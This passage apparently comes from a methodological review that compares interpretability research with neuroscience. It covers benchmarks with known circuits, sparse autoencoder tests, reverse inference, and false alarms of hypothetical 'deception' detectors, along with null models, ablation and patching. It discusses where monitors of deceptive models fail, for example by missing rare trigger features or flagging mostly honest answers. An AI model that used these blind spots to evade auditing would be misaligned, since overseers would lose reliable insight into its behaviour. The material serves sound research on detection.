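All of these networks learned gradually, so gradual learning does not guarantee that similar activity means a similar mechanism. Gradual learning may even make mechanisms harder to tell apart if different designs trained on the same images end up with similar activity. When Han and colleagues compared many networks with recordings from monkeys, the networks' scores had a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of four visual areas. One design, AlexNet, predicted the monkey neurons about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet.

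### A simulated zebrafish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a target closer to a real animal. They simulated a larval zebrafish that swims in response to moving stripes, with a circuit of 36 neural units based on experiments. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of programs to predict the activity of those units. The researchers trained the programs on three patterns of motion and tested them on a fourth.

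The best program had just over a tenth of the error of standard forecasting methods on new data from the three familiar patterns, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the fourth. Its internal connections were also wrong. In the simulated fish, a group of units called the late pretectum responds to input from the early pretectum, and its units are not connected to each other. The program made little use of that input and instead made the late pretectum depend on its own past activity.

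Lueckmann and colleagues repeated the search with a wiring diagram that showed which connections existed but not how strong they were. For the fourth pattern, the error in the best new program's connections was more than 30 times lower than before, and the error in its response to a sudden disturbance was more than five times lower. Part of the improvement in the connections came directly from the diagram, which ruled out connections within the late pretectum. The program still had to infer which connections were excitatory or inhibitory and how strong they were, and its results were largely correct.

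A language model's wiring is already known, but it would help much less. Every layer can use what all the earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so the wiring diagram rules out few connections.

Lueckmann and colleagues also found that when they left out what the fish saw, the true equations of the circuit predicted its activity worse than a forecast based on average past activity. An experimenter who ranked models by prediction alone would have rejected the correct one. Anyone who fits a dynamical model to a language model's activations without supplying the tokens runs the same risk.

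### Transformers that follow a known program

Researchers who plant a hidden behaviour in a model know what they trained it to do but not how it does it. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers also know the mechanism. However, compiled transformers are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

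Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic transformers to follow known programs. Suppose a program first computes s = a + b and then returns s + c. The training works as follows:

1. Assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer, such as an attention head.
2. Run the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). The program returns 6 for the first, and s is 9 for the second.
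3. Run the first input again, but give the component for s its activation from the second input. The program would now return 9 + 3 = 12, so train the transformer to do the same.
4. Make the same kind of swap in components that have no assigned step, and train the transformer to return 6 as before.

Without step 4, unassigned components performed part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues made 86 such models and used 16 of them to test methods that search for a circuit, meaning the components and connections that carry out a task. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the true circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

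A method called ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect on the output, did significantly better than all but one of the other four methods. The exception was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates those effects from gradients averaged over several points. The basic version of edge attribution patching, without this averaging, performed poorly. This may be partly because training had left the benchmark's models with unusually small gradients.

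In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues report the newest scores on models of this type. They trained a network on 25 models with known circuits to recognise which connections belong to a circuit, then tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, or 0.926 in a version that could not pass information between neighbouring connections. A different method, which they adapted from research on graph networks and fitted separately to each model, scored 0.950.

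A high AUROC can still come with many false positives when the circuit is small. If 20 of 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, a method with an AUROC of 0.95 could find 18 of them and also include about 120 wrong ones. Tan and colleagues also point out that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so their network would have no such examples to train on.

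Even in these models, the known circuit is correct only for some interventions. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with average values had no effect, but setting them to zero did. The models are also very small, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a large language model.

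The comparison of compiled and trained transformers counts against the essay's explanation. Both kinds followed the same programs, but the circuits appeared to be harder to find in the trained ones. If human engineering were the main obstacle, they should have been harder to find in the compiled ones. The more important difference may be that a compiled transformer has separate components for the steps of one program, while the 6502 uses the same few parts for every instruction.

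### Sparse autoencoders and probes with known features

The transformers in *InterpBench* have too few features to test sparse autoencoders, so researchers test them on artificial activations, which they generate by adding up feature directions they chose. The superposition hypothesis is therefore true of these activations by design.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features could occur only together with a more general one, as "dog" implies "animal". They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that makes no errors, to measure how well each SAE feature detected its closest true feature. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Logistic regression probes reached 0.974, but they were trained with labels for each feature, which SAEs don't have.

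The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other types but was poor at recovering the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the true features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further, while the features it learned got worse.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and configured each SAE with the correct number of features.

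| Type of SAE | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features varied in frequency, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not show that most of them had missed over 90% of the features. The features they found were almost all among the most common, so a feature for a rare trigger phrase would probably be missing.

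Crowding probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. By the estimate used earlier for superposition, other active features add an error of about 0.45 to each reading in Korznikov and colleagues' data and about 0.2 in *SynthSAEBench*. But crowding can't explain all of it, because TopK recovered nearly every feature when all features were equally common.

The true features of real language models are unknown, so researchers have to rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they restricted some weights to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. However, the version that matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability was only partly random. Its feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity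 of at least 0.8 to their random starting values, so training could still change up to 36% of each direction's squared length.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested several of the standard scores on artificial data with known features. One score measures how well a researcher can remove a bias from a probe by switching off the SAE features linked to that bias. When Chanin switched off many features, SAEs with better features tended to score worse. On a real language model, this score and a related one fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The most reliable score Chanin tested uses a few SAE features at a time to classify text in 113 data sets, but even this score distinguished poorly between variants of the same type of SAE.

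*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods locate a variable that a real language model needs for a task. Distributed alignment search did best. This supervised method looks for directions along which changing the model's activity affects the output as changing the variable should. SAE features did no better than single neurons.

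## Reverse inference and false positives

Researchers who plant features or circuits in a test system can check every finding against what they planted. But when a "deception" feature fires in a real language model, an investigator has to infer from the activity alone what the model is doing. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they infer a mental state from a brain scan, and they have documented two kinds of mistake. The activity may be real but mean something else, or it may appear in the data only by chance.

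### Inferring a mental state from activity

Suppose that a brain area becomes active whenever people are afraid. If a scan of a new volunteer shows activity there, the volunteer may still not be afraid, because surprise, pain or hard concentration may activate the same area. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, analysed this kind of argument, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. It has three steps:

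1. Area Z was active during the present task.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people used mental process X.
3. Therefore people use process X in the present task.

This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid only if no other process activated area Z. In one of Poldrack's examples, researchers found that the striatum was more active in rats suckling pups than in rats on cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

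Activity in area Z can still be evidence for process X, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability of process X before anyone looks at the scan. In terms of odds, the scan multiplies the prior odds of X by the Bayes factor:

P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The Bayes factor is high if area Z is selective, meaning that it is active much more often with process X than without it. Poldrack estimated it for Broca's area, which researchers often link to language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5%). The Bayes factor is therefore 2.3, which would raise a probability of 50% to only 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

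Neuroscientists were still arguing against informal reverse inference years later. In 2011, Poldrack and 44 colleagues wrote to *The New York Times* about an article that interpreted insula activity as love of iPhones. They pointed out that studies of decision making link the insula more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

### Rare deception and false alarms

Even a very selective detector can be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose a detector fires on 95% of a model's deceptive answers and 1% of its honest ones. Its Bayes factor is 95, about 40 times that of Broca's area. The table shows how it would perform on 100,000 answers.

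| | One answer in 1,000 is deceptive | One answer in 10 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 100 | 10,000 |
| Alarms on deceptive answers | 95 | 9,500 |
| Alarms on honest answers | 999 | 900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 91% |

The detector is the same in both columns, and only the prior differs. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the detector must fire on no more than about one honest answer in 9,500 for 90% of its alarms to be right. Counting only the cases where a second detector with the same error rates also fires would raise the share of right alarms from 9% to 90%, if the two detectors' errors were independent. But detectors trained on the same data will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add little.

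The false alarms are especially likely to mislead an investigator who expects to find deception. A model that never deceives anyone would set off about 100 alarms in 10,000 answers, and such an investigator, reading only those answers, could easily find something suspicious in some of them.

### Features with misleading labels

Because researchers rarely have time to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder by hand, they usually have a language model label each feature from some of the texts on which it fires most strongly. If a feature fires on 10,000 tokens and the 20 strongest examples all concern lying, the model will probably label it "lying", but nobody has looked at the other 9,980 tokens. Anyone who sees the feature fire at an ordinary strength and concludes that the text concerns lying is making a reverse inference. Concluding that the model being studied is itself lying requires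 a further inference, because the examples were texts about lying.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes many features whose automatic labels did not match when they fired or their effects in steering. It also suggests that the features in well-known demonstrations may not be typical.

Ma and Liang (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested candidate "reasoning" features chosen by contrasting reasoning with other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, between 45% and 90% of the features activated when Ma and Liang inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. For the remaining features, a language model searching for counterexamples found texts without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. Ma and Liang suggest that the sparsity penalty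 favours simple cues that accompany reasoning over the varied forms that reasoning takes.

Ma and Liang's results show that the features are not specific to reasoning. But Ma and Liang designed the inputs to activate the features, so the results do not give the false positive rate on ordinary text, which is needed to apply Bayes' rule.

A label can also be too broad, so that the feature misses cases the label covers. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests for this using features whose labels describe a meaning and that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. If the labels are right, the features should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the script can change while the words stay the same. An auditor who trusted a feature that works in English and Russian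 but not in Serbian would take its failure to fire on a Serbian text as evidence that the meaning was absent.

### Vectors named after emotions

Researchers can also start from the concept and build a vector for it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences the emotion. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, averaged the results for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions.

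The emotion vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed the principal components that explained half of the variance in emotionally neutral text. They also wrote prompts in which only a number changes, such as the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Activity along the vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, and a response to individual emotional words could not explain this change.

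The vectors therefore seem to represent emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they track whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, and do not by themselves track any one character's emotional state, including the assistant's. The "desperate" vector may be active because the assistant is acting desperately, or because the user has just received an eviction notice.

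The "loving" vector illustrates the problem of selectivity. It was active for all 12 test prompts that described emotional situations, including one in which someone was breaking into the user's home. Knowing only that the vector is active therefore gives a Bayes factor of 1 for distinguishing among these situations. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects the assistant's tendency to respond with empathy, which is plausible. They also found that steering with emotion vectors changes the model's behaviour, but the effect of adding a vector doesn't establish why it is active in a particular conversation. They state that their findings do not imply that the model has any subjective experience of emotions.

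*How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, concludes that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models. Such monitoring would consist entirely of reverse inferences, so anyone doing it would need to know the false-alarm rate of every vector they used.

A "deception" vector built from stories about liars would have the same ambiguity. It would probably be active when a user complains about a dishonest colleague, even if the model replies honestly. Contrasting honest with dishonest instructions avoids the stories but creates another problem. In the four-cell example, that contrast identified the encoder of the instruction rather than the encoder of truth.

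### Measuring selectivity in a model

Selectivity is much easier to measure in a language model than in a brain. Each of Poldrack's 3,222 comparisons required scanning people. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* describes later attempts to decode a broad range of mental processes using databases of such comparisons. It explains that most brain decoders distinguish only a few states within one experiment, and that there is little evidence they work for new laboratories, designs or people.

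A researcher can run millions of texts through a language model and record exactly when a feature fires, a larger sample than any brain scanner could provide. If a feature never fires on a random sample of 30,000 honest answers, its false-positive rate is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. If it also fires on 95% of deceptive answers, at least 90% of the answers it flags would be deceptive, even when only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive.

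However, measuring a false-alarm rate requires knowing which answers are honest. This is easy when the researcher tells the model to lie, but an auditor is usually looking for deception that nobody asked for. The rate also applies only to answers like those in the sample. A detector that almost never fires on trivia questions may fire constantly on fiction, negotiation or questions about fraud. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their vectors over several large collections of documents but mainly examined the passages with the strongest activity. This checks whether strong activity has the expected meaning, but doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for weaker activity.

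The categories may also be too coarse. Poldrack's database had a category for language but not for the finer processes in psychological theories, and Poldrack argued that strong reverse inferences would need a better list of mental processes. "Deception" may likewise cover several processes in a model, such as playing a role, leaving out a fact and stating something false to please the user. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) note that neural parts and cognitive functions rarely match one to one. They recommend working out what a model computes and by what steps, and using this to guide the search for the parts that carry out each step.

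Poldrack's other remedy is to raise the prior, for example with evidence from behaviour. In the table above, only 9% of the answers that the detector flags are deceptive. If an auditor used it only on answers that contradict what the model said elsewhere, and one in ten of those was deceptive, 91% of the flagged answers would be deceptive, provided that the detector's error rates stayed the same.

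### Significant activity in a dead salmon

Statistical errors can also make activity appear where there is none. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis found that 16 of the 8,064 voxels (small volumes) in the search area were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest (p < 0.001), including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

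With 8,064 tests at that threshold, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Sixteen is unsurprising too, because the analysis smooths the image, which makes neighbouring voxels tend to pass together. Smoothing also weakens the common safeguard of accepting only groups of several adjacent voxels. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at a much more lenient threshold.

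These corrections were already available in every major software package. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 74% of the relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used them, compared with 21% of the researchers at one conference poster session. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the salmon study with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

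Interpretability researchers run even more tests. If an analyst compares 16,384 features between honest and deceptive answers at p < 0.001, about 16 will pass even if none of the 16,384 is related to deception.

### Circular analysis

A related problem arises when researchers select part of their data and then use the same data to measure the effect in that part. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this double dipping. The selection favours voxels or neurons in which noise happened to push the measurement in the desired direction, so the measured effect is too large, even if the researchers correct for the number of tests.

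The website of the research unit MRC CBU illustrates this with a simulated brain region under four conditions, A to D. The region responds equally to A and B. When the researchers used the difference between A and D to choose voxels, the response to A also appeared stronger than the response to B (p < 0.01), because the selection had favoured voxels with a high value for A. The false difference disappeared when they used independent data to choose the voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also ran widely used analyses on pure noise and found that both ordinary activation analysis and decoding patterns across voxels could produce false effects.

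Selecting neurons can mislead in the same way. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which a manipulation has no overall effect on firing rates. The researchers then split the neurons by baseline rate and find that rates rose in the low group and fell in the high group. This would happen even without the manipulation, since some neurons were in the low group only because noise had lowered their measured baseline. Harrasse and colleagues made a similar selection when they transplanted regimes into a base model only on problems it had already failed.

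Suppose an analyst searches through 16,384 features that contain only independent Gaussian noise. The analyst records them on 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers, and keeps the feature whose mean on the deceptive answers most exceeds its mean on the honest ones. Selection bias will typically produce a difference of about four standard errors, or 0.8 standard deviations. In this sample, the feature will rank a random deceptive answer above a random honest one more than 70% of the time, but on new answers it will do so only 50% of the time.

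To guard against false positives from noise, researchers can choose the feature, layer and threshold on one set of answers and report the accuracy on another. This does not protect against a confound, such as answer length, that both sets share.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) uses the term circularity more broadly, for studies that present a consequence of known facts as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a model that already includes the known facts. The random walk is such a model for curved paths through the layers of a transformer.

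### Probes on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson of the salmon study to language models. The experimenters fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an early transformer, that had random weights and no training. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence and tested whether each principal component in each layer correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several correlations had p < 0.05 before correction for multiple comparisons, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

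The correlations are false positives from multiple comparisons, as in the salmon study, and a correction would probably remove them. The probe, however, succeeds because even a random network contains information about sentiment. The network gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different vectors, and its random layers preserve much of that difference. A classifier can therefore learn which words are positive even though the network has learned nothing. The probe's success doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

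*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The examples in the last column come from other studies and the cases above.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on noise, random starting weights or uncorrected tests | The salmon's 16 voxels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | A linear readout for exclusive-or |
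| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two models of the same prefrontal recordings, one with changed dynamics and one with changed inputs |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | Decodable sentiment as evidence that a network computes sentiment |

To find out what training contributed, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies and k of them score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

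p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even 20 copies can give a significant result at the 0.05 level. The experimenters used 100 copies for each of three probing tasks.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies. At the 5% level, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched the trained one at each layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

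The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. Earlier researchers had used this kind of prediction as evidence that language models represent the world. Here the experimenters kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the last layers they were clearly better than the random ones. Training the layers therefore added some geographic information, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

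A result that does not beat a random network can still be useful, for example to an auditor who only wants to know whether a text is positive. An auditor who wants to know what the model itself computed also needs to know whether it computed the sentiment or merely passed on the words.

### Incompatible explanations of the same behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because more data of the same kind cannot solve it. Its example is a network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

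Suppose units A and B can each produce a model's output alone, and a researcher looks for the circuit responsible by setting all units outside a candidate circuit to zero. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help the researcher choose between A and B, since they are interchangeable. If an auditor found only A and disabled it to stop an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour would continue because B would still produce it.

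More informative experiments can settle this case. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the circuit with both units. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and backup pathways may become active only in some contexts.

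Probes and sparse autoencoders have a different version of the problem, in which many models fit the same activations. Restricting the permitted explanations helps, for example by penalising complicated probes, but researchers should report the restriction as an assumption. The paper also cites a proof that, with sufficiently flexible maps between a network and a proposed algorithm, researchers can find a matching algorithm even in a random network.

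One objection is that a network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that anyone who believes this still needs evidence that singles out the algorithm. Until they have it, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, rather than just one. An auditor can still act on whatever those explanations have in common.

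### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs can also find apparently meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the results with those from several randomised versions. In some versions, they replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the model's input did not identify the word.

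A language model was used to score how interpretable each feature was. The language model wrote a description of the feature from examples, then used that description to judge whether markers in other examples were on the tokens that activated the feature. Scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Language is already sparse, since only a few of all possible words and topics occur in any passage. If an activation is a combination x = Dz of a few active features z, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

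Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE could in principle still find them. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even increase it.

The features in the random models were simpler, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the random models, features in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A description like "fires on the word *the*" is easy to get right, so a feature can score well without reflecting anything the model has learned.

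Some earlier studies found a clearer difference between trained and random networks. In one-layer transformers, interpretability scores distinguished them well. In models that had learned chess, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. They argue that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that words are. Chess may therefore be a better test of what training adds, since the input itself reveals less about these concepts. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores cannot prove that SAEs learn something from trained models.

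Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Besides the partly random version described earlier, they tested one that fixed the feature directions at random and learned only when each feature fires. Another fixed the weights that determine when features fire at random and learned the features' directions and thresholds. Across their tests, the restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and scored 0.69 instead of 0.72 at classifying text with a few features. Good scores may therefore be weak evidence of the dictionary's quality, even when the language model has learned a great deal.

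### Choosing a null model

A null model removes one possible source of a result and keeps the others, so the right choice depends on the claim.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could the method get this score by fitting noise? |
| Fully random network | Did training contribute to the result? |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
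| One random block in a trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Partly trained network | When during training did the structure appear? |
| New random vector for every token | Does the result depend on which words are in the text? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Does the result depend on individual units? |
| SAE with random directions | Did learning the dictionary matter? |
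| Surrogates with the same means and covariances | Is there structure beyond these simple statistics? |
| Random walk or shuffled updates | Is there structure beyond the continuity of a running sum? |

Most of these controls take little compute. Rotations and shuffled labels don't require retraining the language model, and researchers can store the activations and reuse them.

The wrong null model can make a result look much stronger than it is. A sentiment probe that beats shuffled labels has found real information about sentiment, but a probe on a BERT with random weights also beats them. A null model can also be too strict for the purpose. For example, an auditor might reject a useful detector because a random network contains the same information.

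Beating every null model in the table does not show that a "deception" feature detects deception. A feature that responds to the topic of lying could also beat them all, because a trained network may well have learned that topic. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs honest answers that resemble the deceptive ones in topic, length and style. If the feature fires as often on honest answers about fraud as on deceptive ones, its Bayes factor for deception in that setting is 1.

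## Intervening on activity to test a mechanism

A feature can perfectly distinguish deceptive from honest answers and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, a researcher has to change the feature's activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Neuroscientists have long done such experiments, and have found that the results can be misleading even when the intervention works as intended.

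### Decodable information and used information

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare decoding to reading the ripples after someone throws block letters into a pond. The right instruments might reveal which word the letters spelled, but the pond does not represent the word. Decoding tests only whether activity carries information about a feature. On the account they use, activity represents the feature only if it also influences behaviour in a way that matters for the task and can misrepresent the feature.

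Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for evidence of the second condition in the human brain. Fifteen volunteers lay in a scanner and viewed pictures of objects. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activity in each small region to tell two categories apart, such as animate and inanimate objects, then measured how far each object's activity lay from the classifier's boundary. If the brain reads the category in a similar way, objects near the boundary should be harder to categorise, so people should respond to them more slowly. The reaction times came from other people, who categorised the same pictures online.

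| Categories | Voxels with decodable information | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 11,745 | 6,410 (animate objects only) |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 (faces only) |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |
| Animate or inanimate, second experiment | 8,824 | 2,015 (animate objects only) |

The gap between the columns probably overstates how much information goes unused. A voxel can miss significance for lack of data, and each correlation in the second experiment used only the 27 animate objects out of 118. A correlation also doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. Colourful objects, for example, might be easier for the classifier to separate and also easier for people to recognise. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore conclude only that the information has a suitable format for guiding behaviour, and say that the critical test requires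 an intervention.

In a language model, that test is easier. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words:

1. Train a linear probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction w of unit length, this replaces h with h − (w·h)w.
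3. Repeat with new probes until they do little better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Compare BERT's accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
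| Part of speech (fine) | 585 | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |

A probe could identify phrase starts from BERT's activity well above the 59% accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, but BERT predicted words equally well without that information. Removing information about dependencies made BERT's word predictions worse, but this result is hard to interpret because removing 738 random directions worsened them almost as much.

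Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance, but they tested only six properties, so even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, but the removal affected only the last step before word prediction, so earlier layers may have used the boundaries. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so BERT may use phrase starts slightly.

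*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) supports the distinction in another way, by controlling what the model has to learn. Probes read a linguistic property about equally well whether or not the model's task required it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite work in which a probe was accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change behaviour. This is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the best direction for reading information often differs from the best one for steering.

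### Lesions, stimulation and patching

Most interventions on a language model have a counterpart in neuroscience.

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | What an effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion or silencing | Destroys a brain region, or switches it off temporarily with light or drugs | Behaviour, at once or after recovery | The behaviour is sensitive to losing the region |
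| Ablation | Sets a model component's output to zero or to its average | Accuracy or token probabilities | The output is sensitive to losing the component on these prompts |
| Stimulation | Makes neurons fire, with current or light | Movements or choices | The region can influence the behaviour |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the activations | The text the model writes | The direction can influence the text |
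| Activation patching | Replaces an activation with the one from another prompt | How far the answer moves towards the other prompt's answer | The activation carries a difference between the prompts that can change the answer |

Activation patching has no close counterpart in neuroscience, because nobody can copy a whole population's activity from one trial into another. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" is −4 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. The researcher then runs the first prompt again with one attention head's output copied from the second, and the difference becomes 2. The patch has closed (2 + 4)/8 = 75% of the gap between the two prompts.

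The result can depend on the direction of the copy. If either of two heads can supply the answer, copying one head's activity from a working prompt into a failing one restores the answer, while copying it from the failing prompt into the working one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, the first copy changes nothing and the second disrupts the answer. Joshi and colleagues support testing in both directions because a component that is sufficient for a behaviour may not be necessary for it.

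### When sudden silencing misleads

Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that Bence Ölveczky's team at Harvard trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When the team temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could no longer do it, which suggested that the task needed this region. Then an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex, and the team decided to destroy the region completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly. The team saw the same result in more rats.

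Zebra finches showed a similar contrast. Temporarily silencing a brain region called Nif ruined the birds' songs, although birds can still sing after permanently losing it. Nif connects to neurons crucial for singing, so suddenly silencing it may have disrupted those neurons too.

Suppose a song neuron fires when its total input exceeds 10. It receives a steady input of 8 from one region and a song signal between 0 and 5 from another. If an experimenter silences the first region, the neuron never fires, even though that region carried no information about the song. If its threshold later falls to 2, the neuron responds to the song exactly as before.

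Setting the output of a language model's component to zero can disrupt the model, because later layers may rely on the constant part of that output. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part and removes only the variation. This may be why Gupta and colleagues found that zeroing components outside a known circuit changed the model's output, while replacing them with averages did not.

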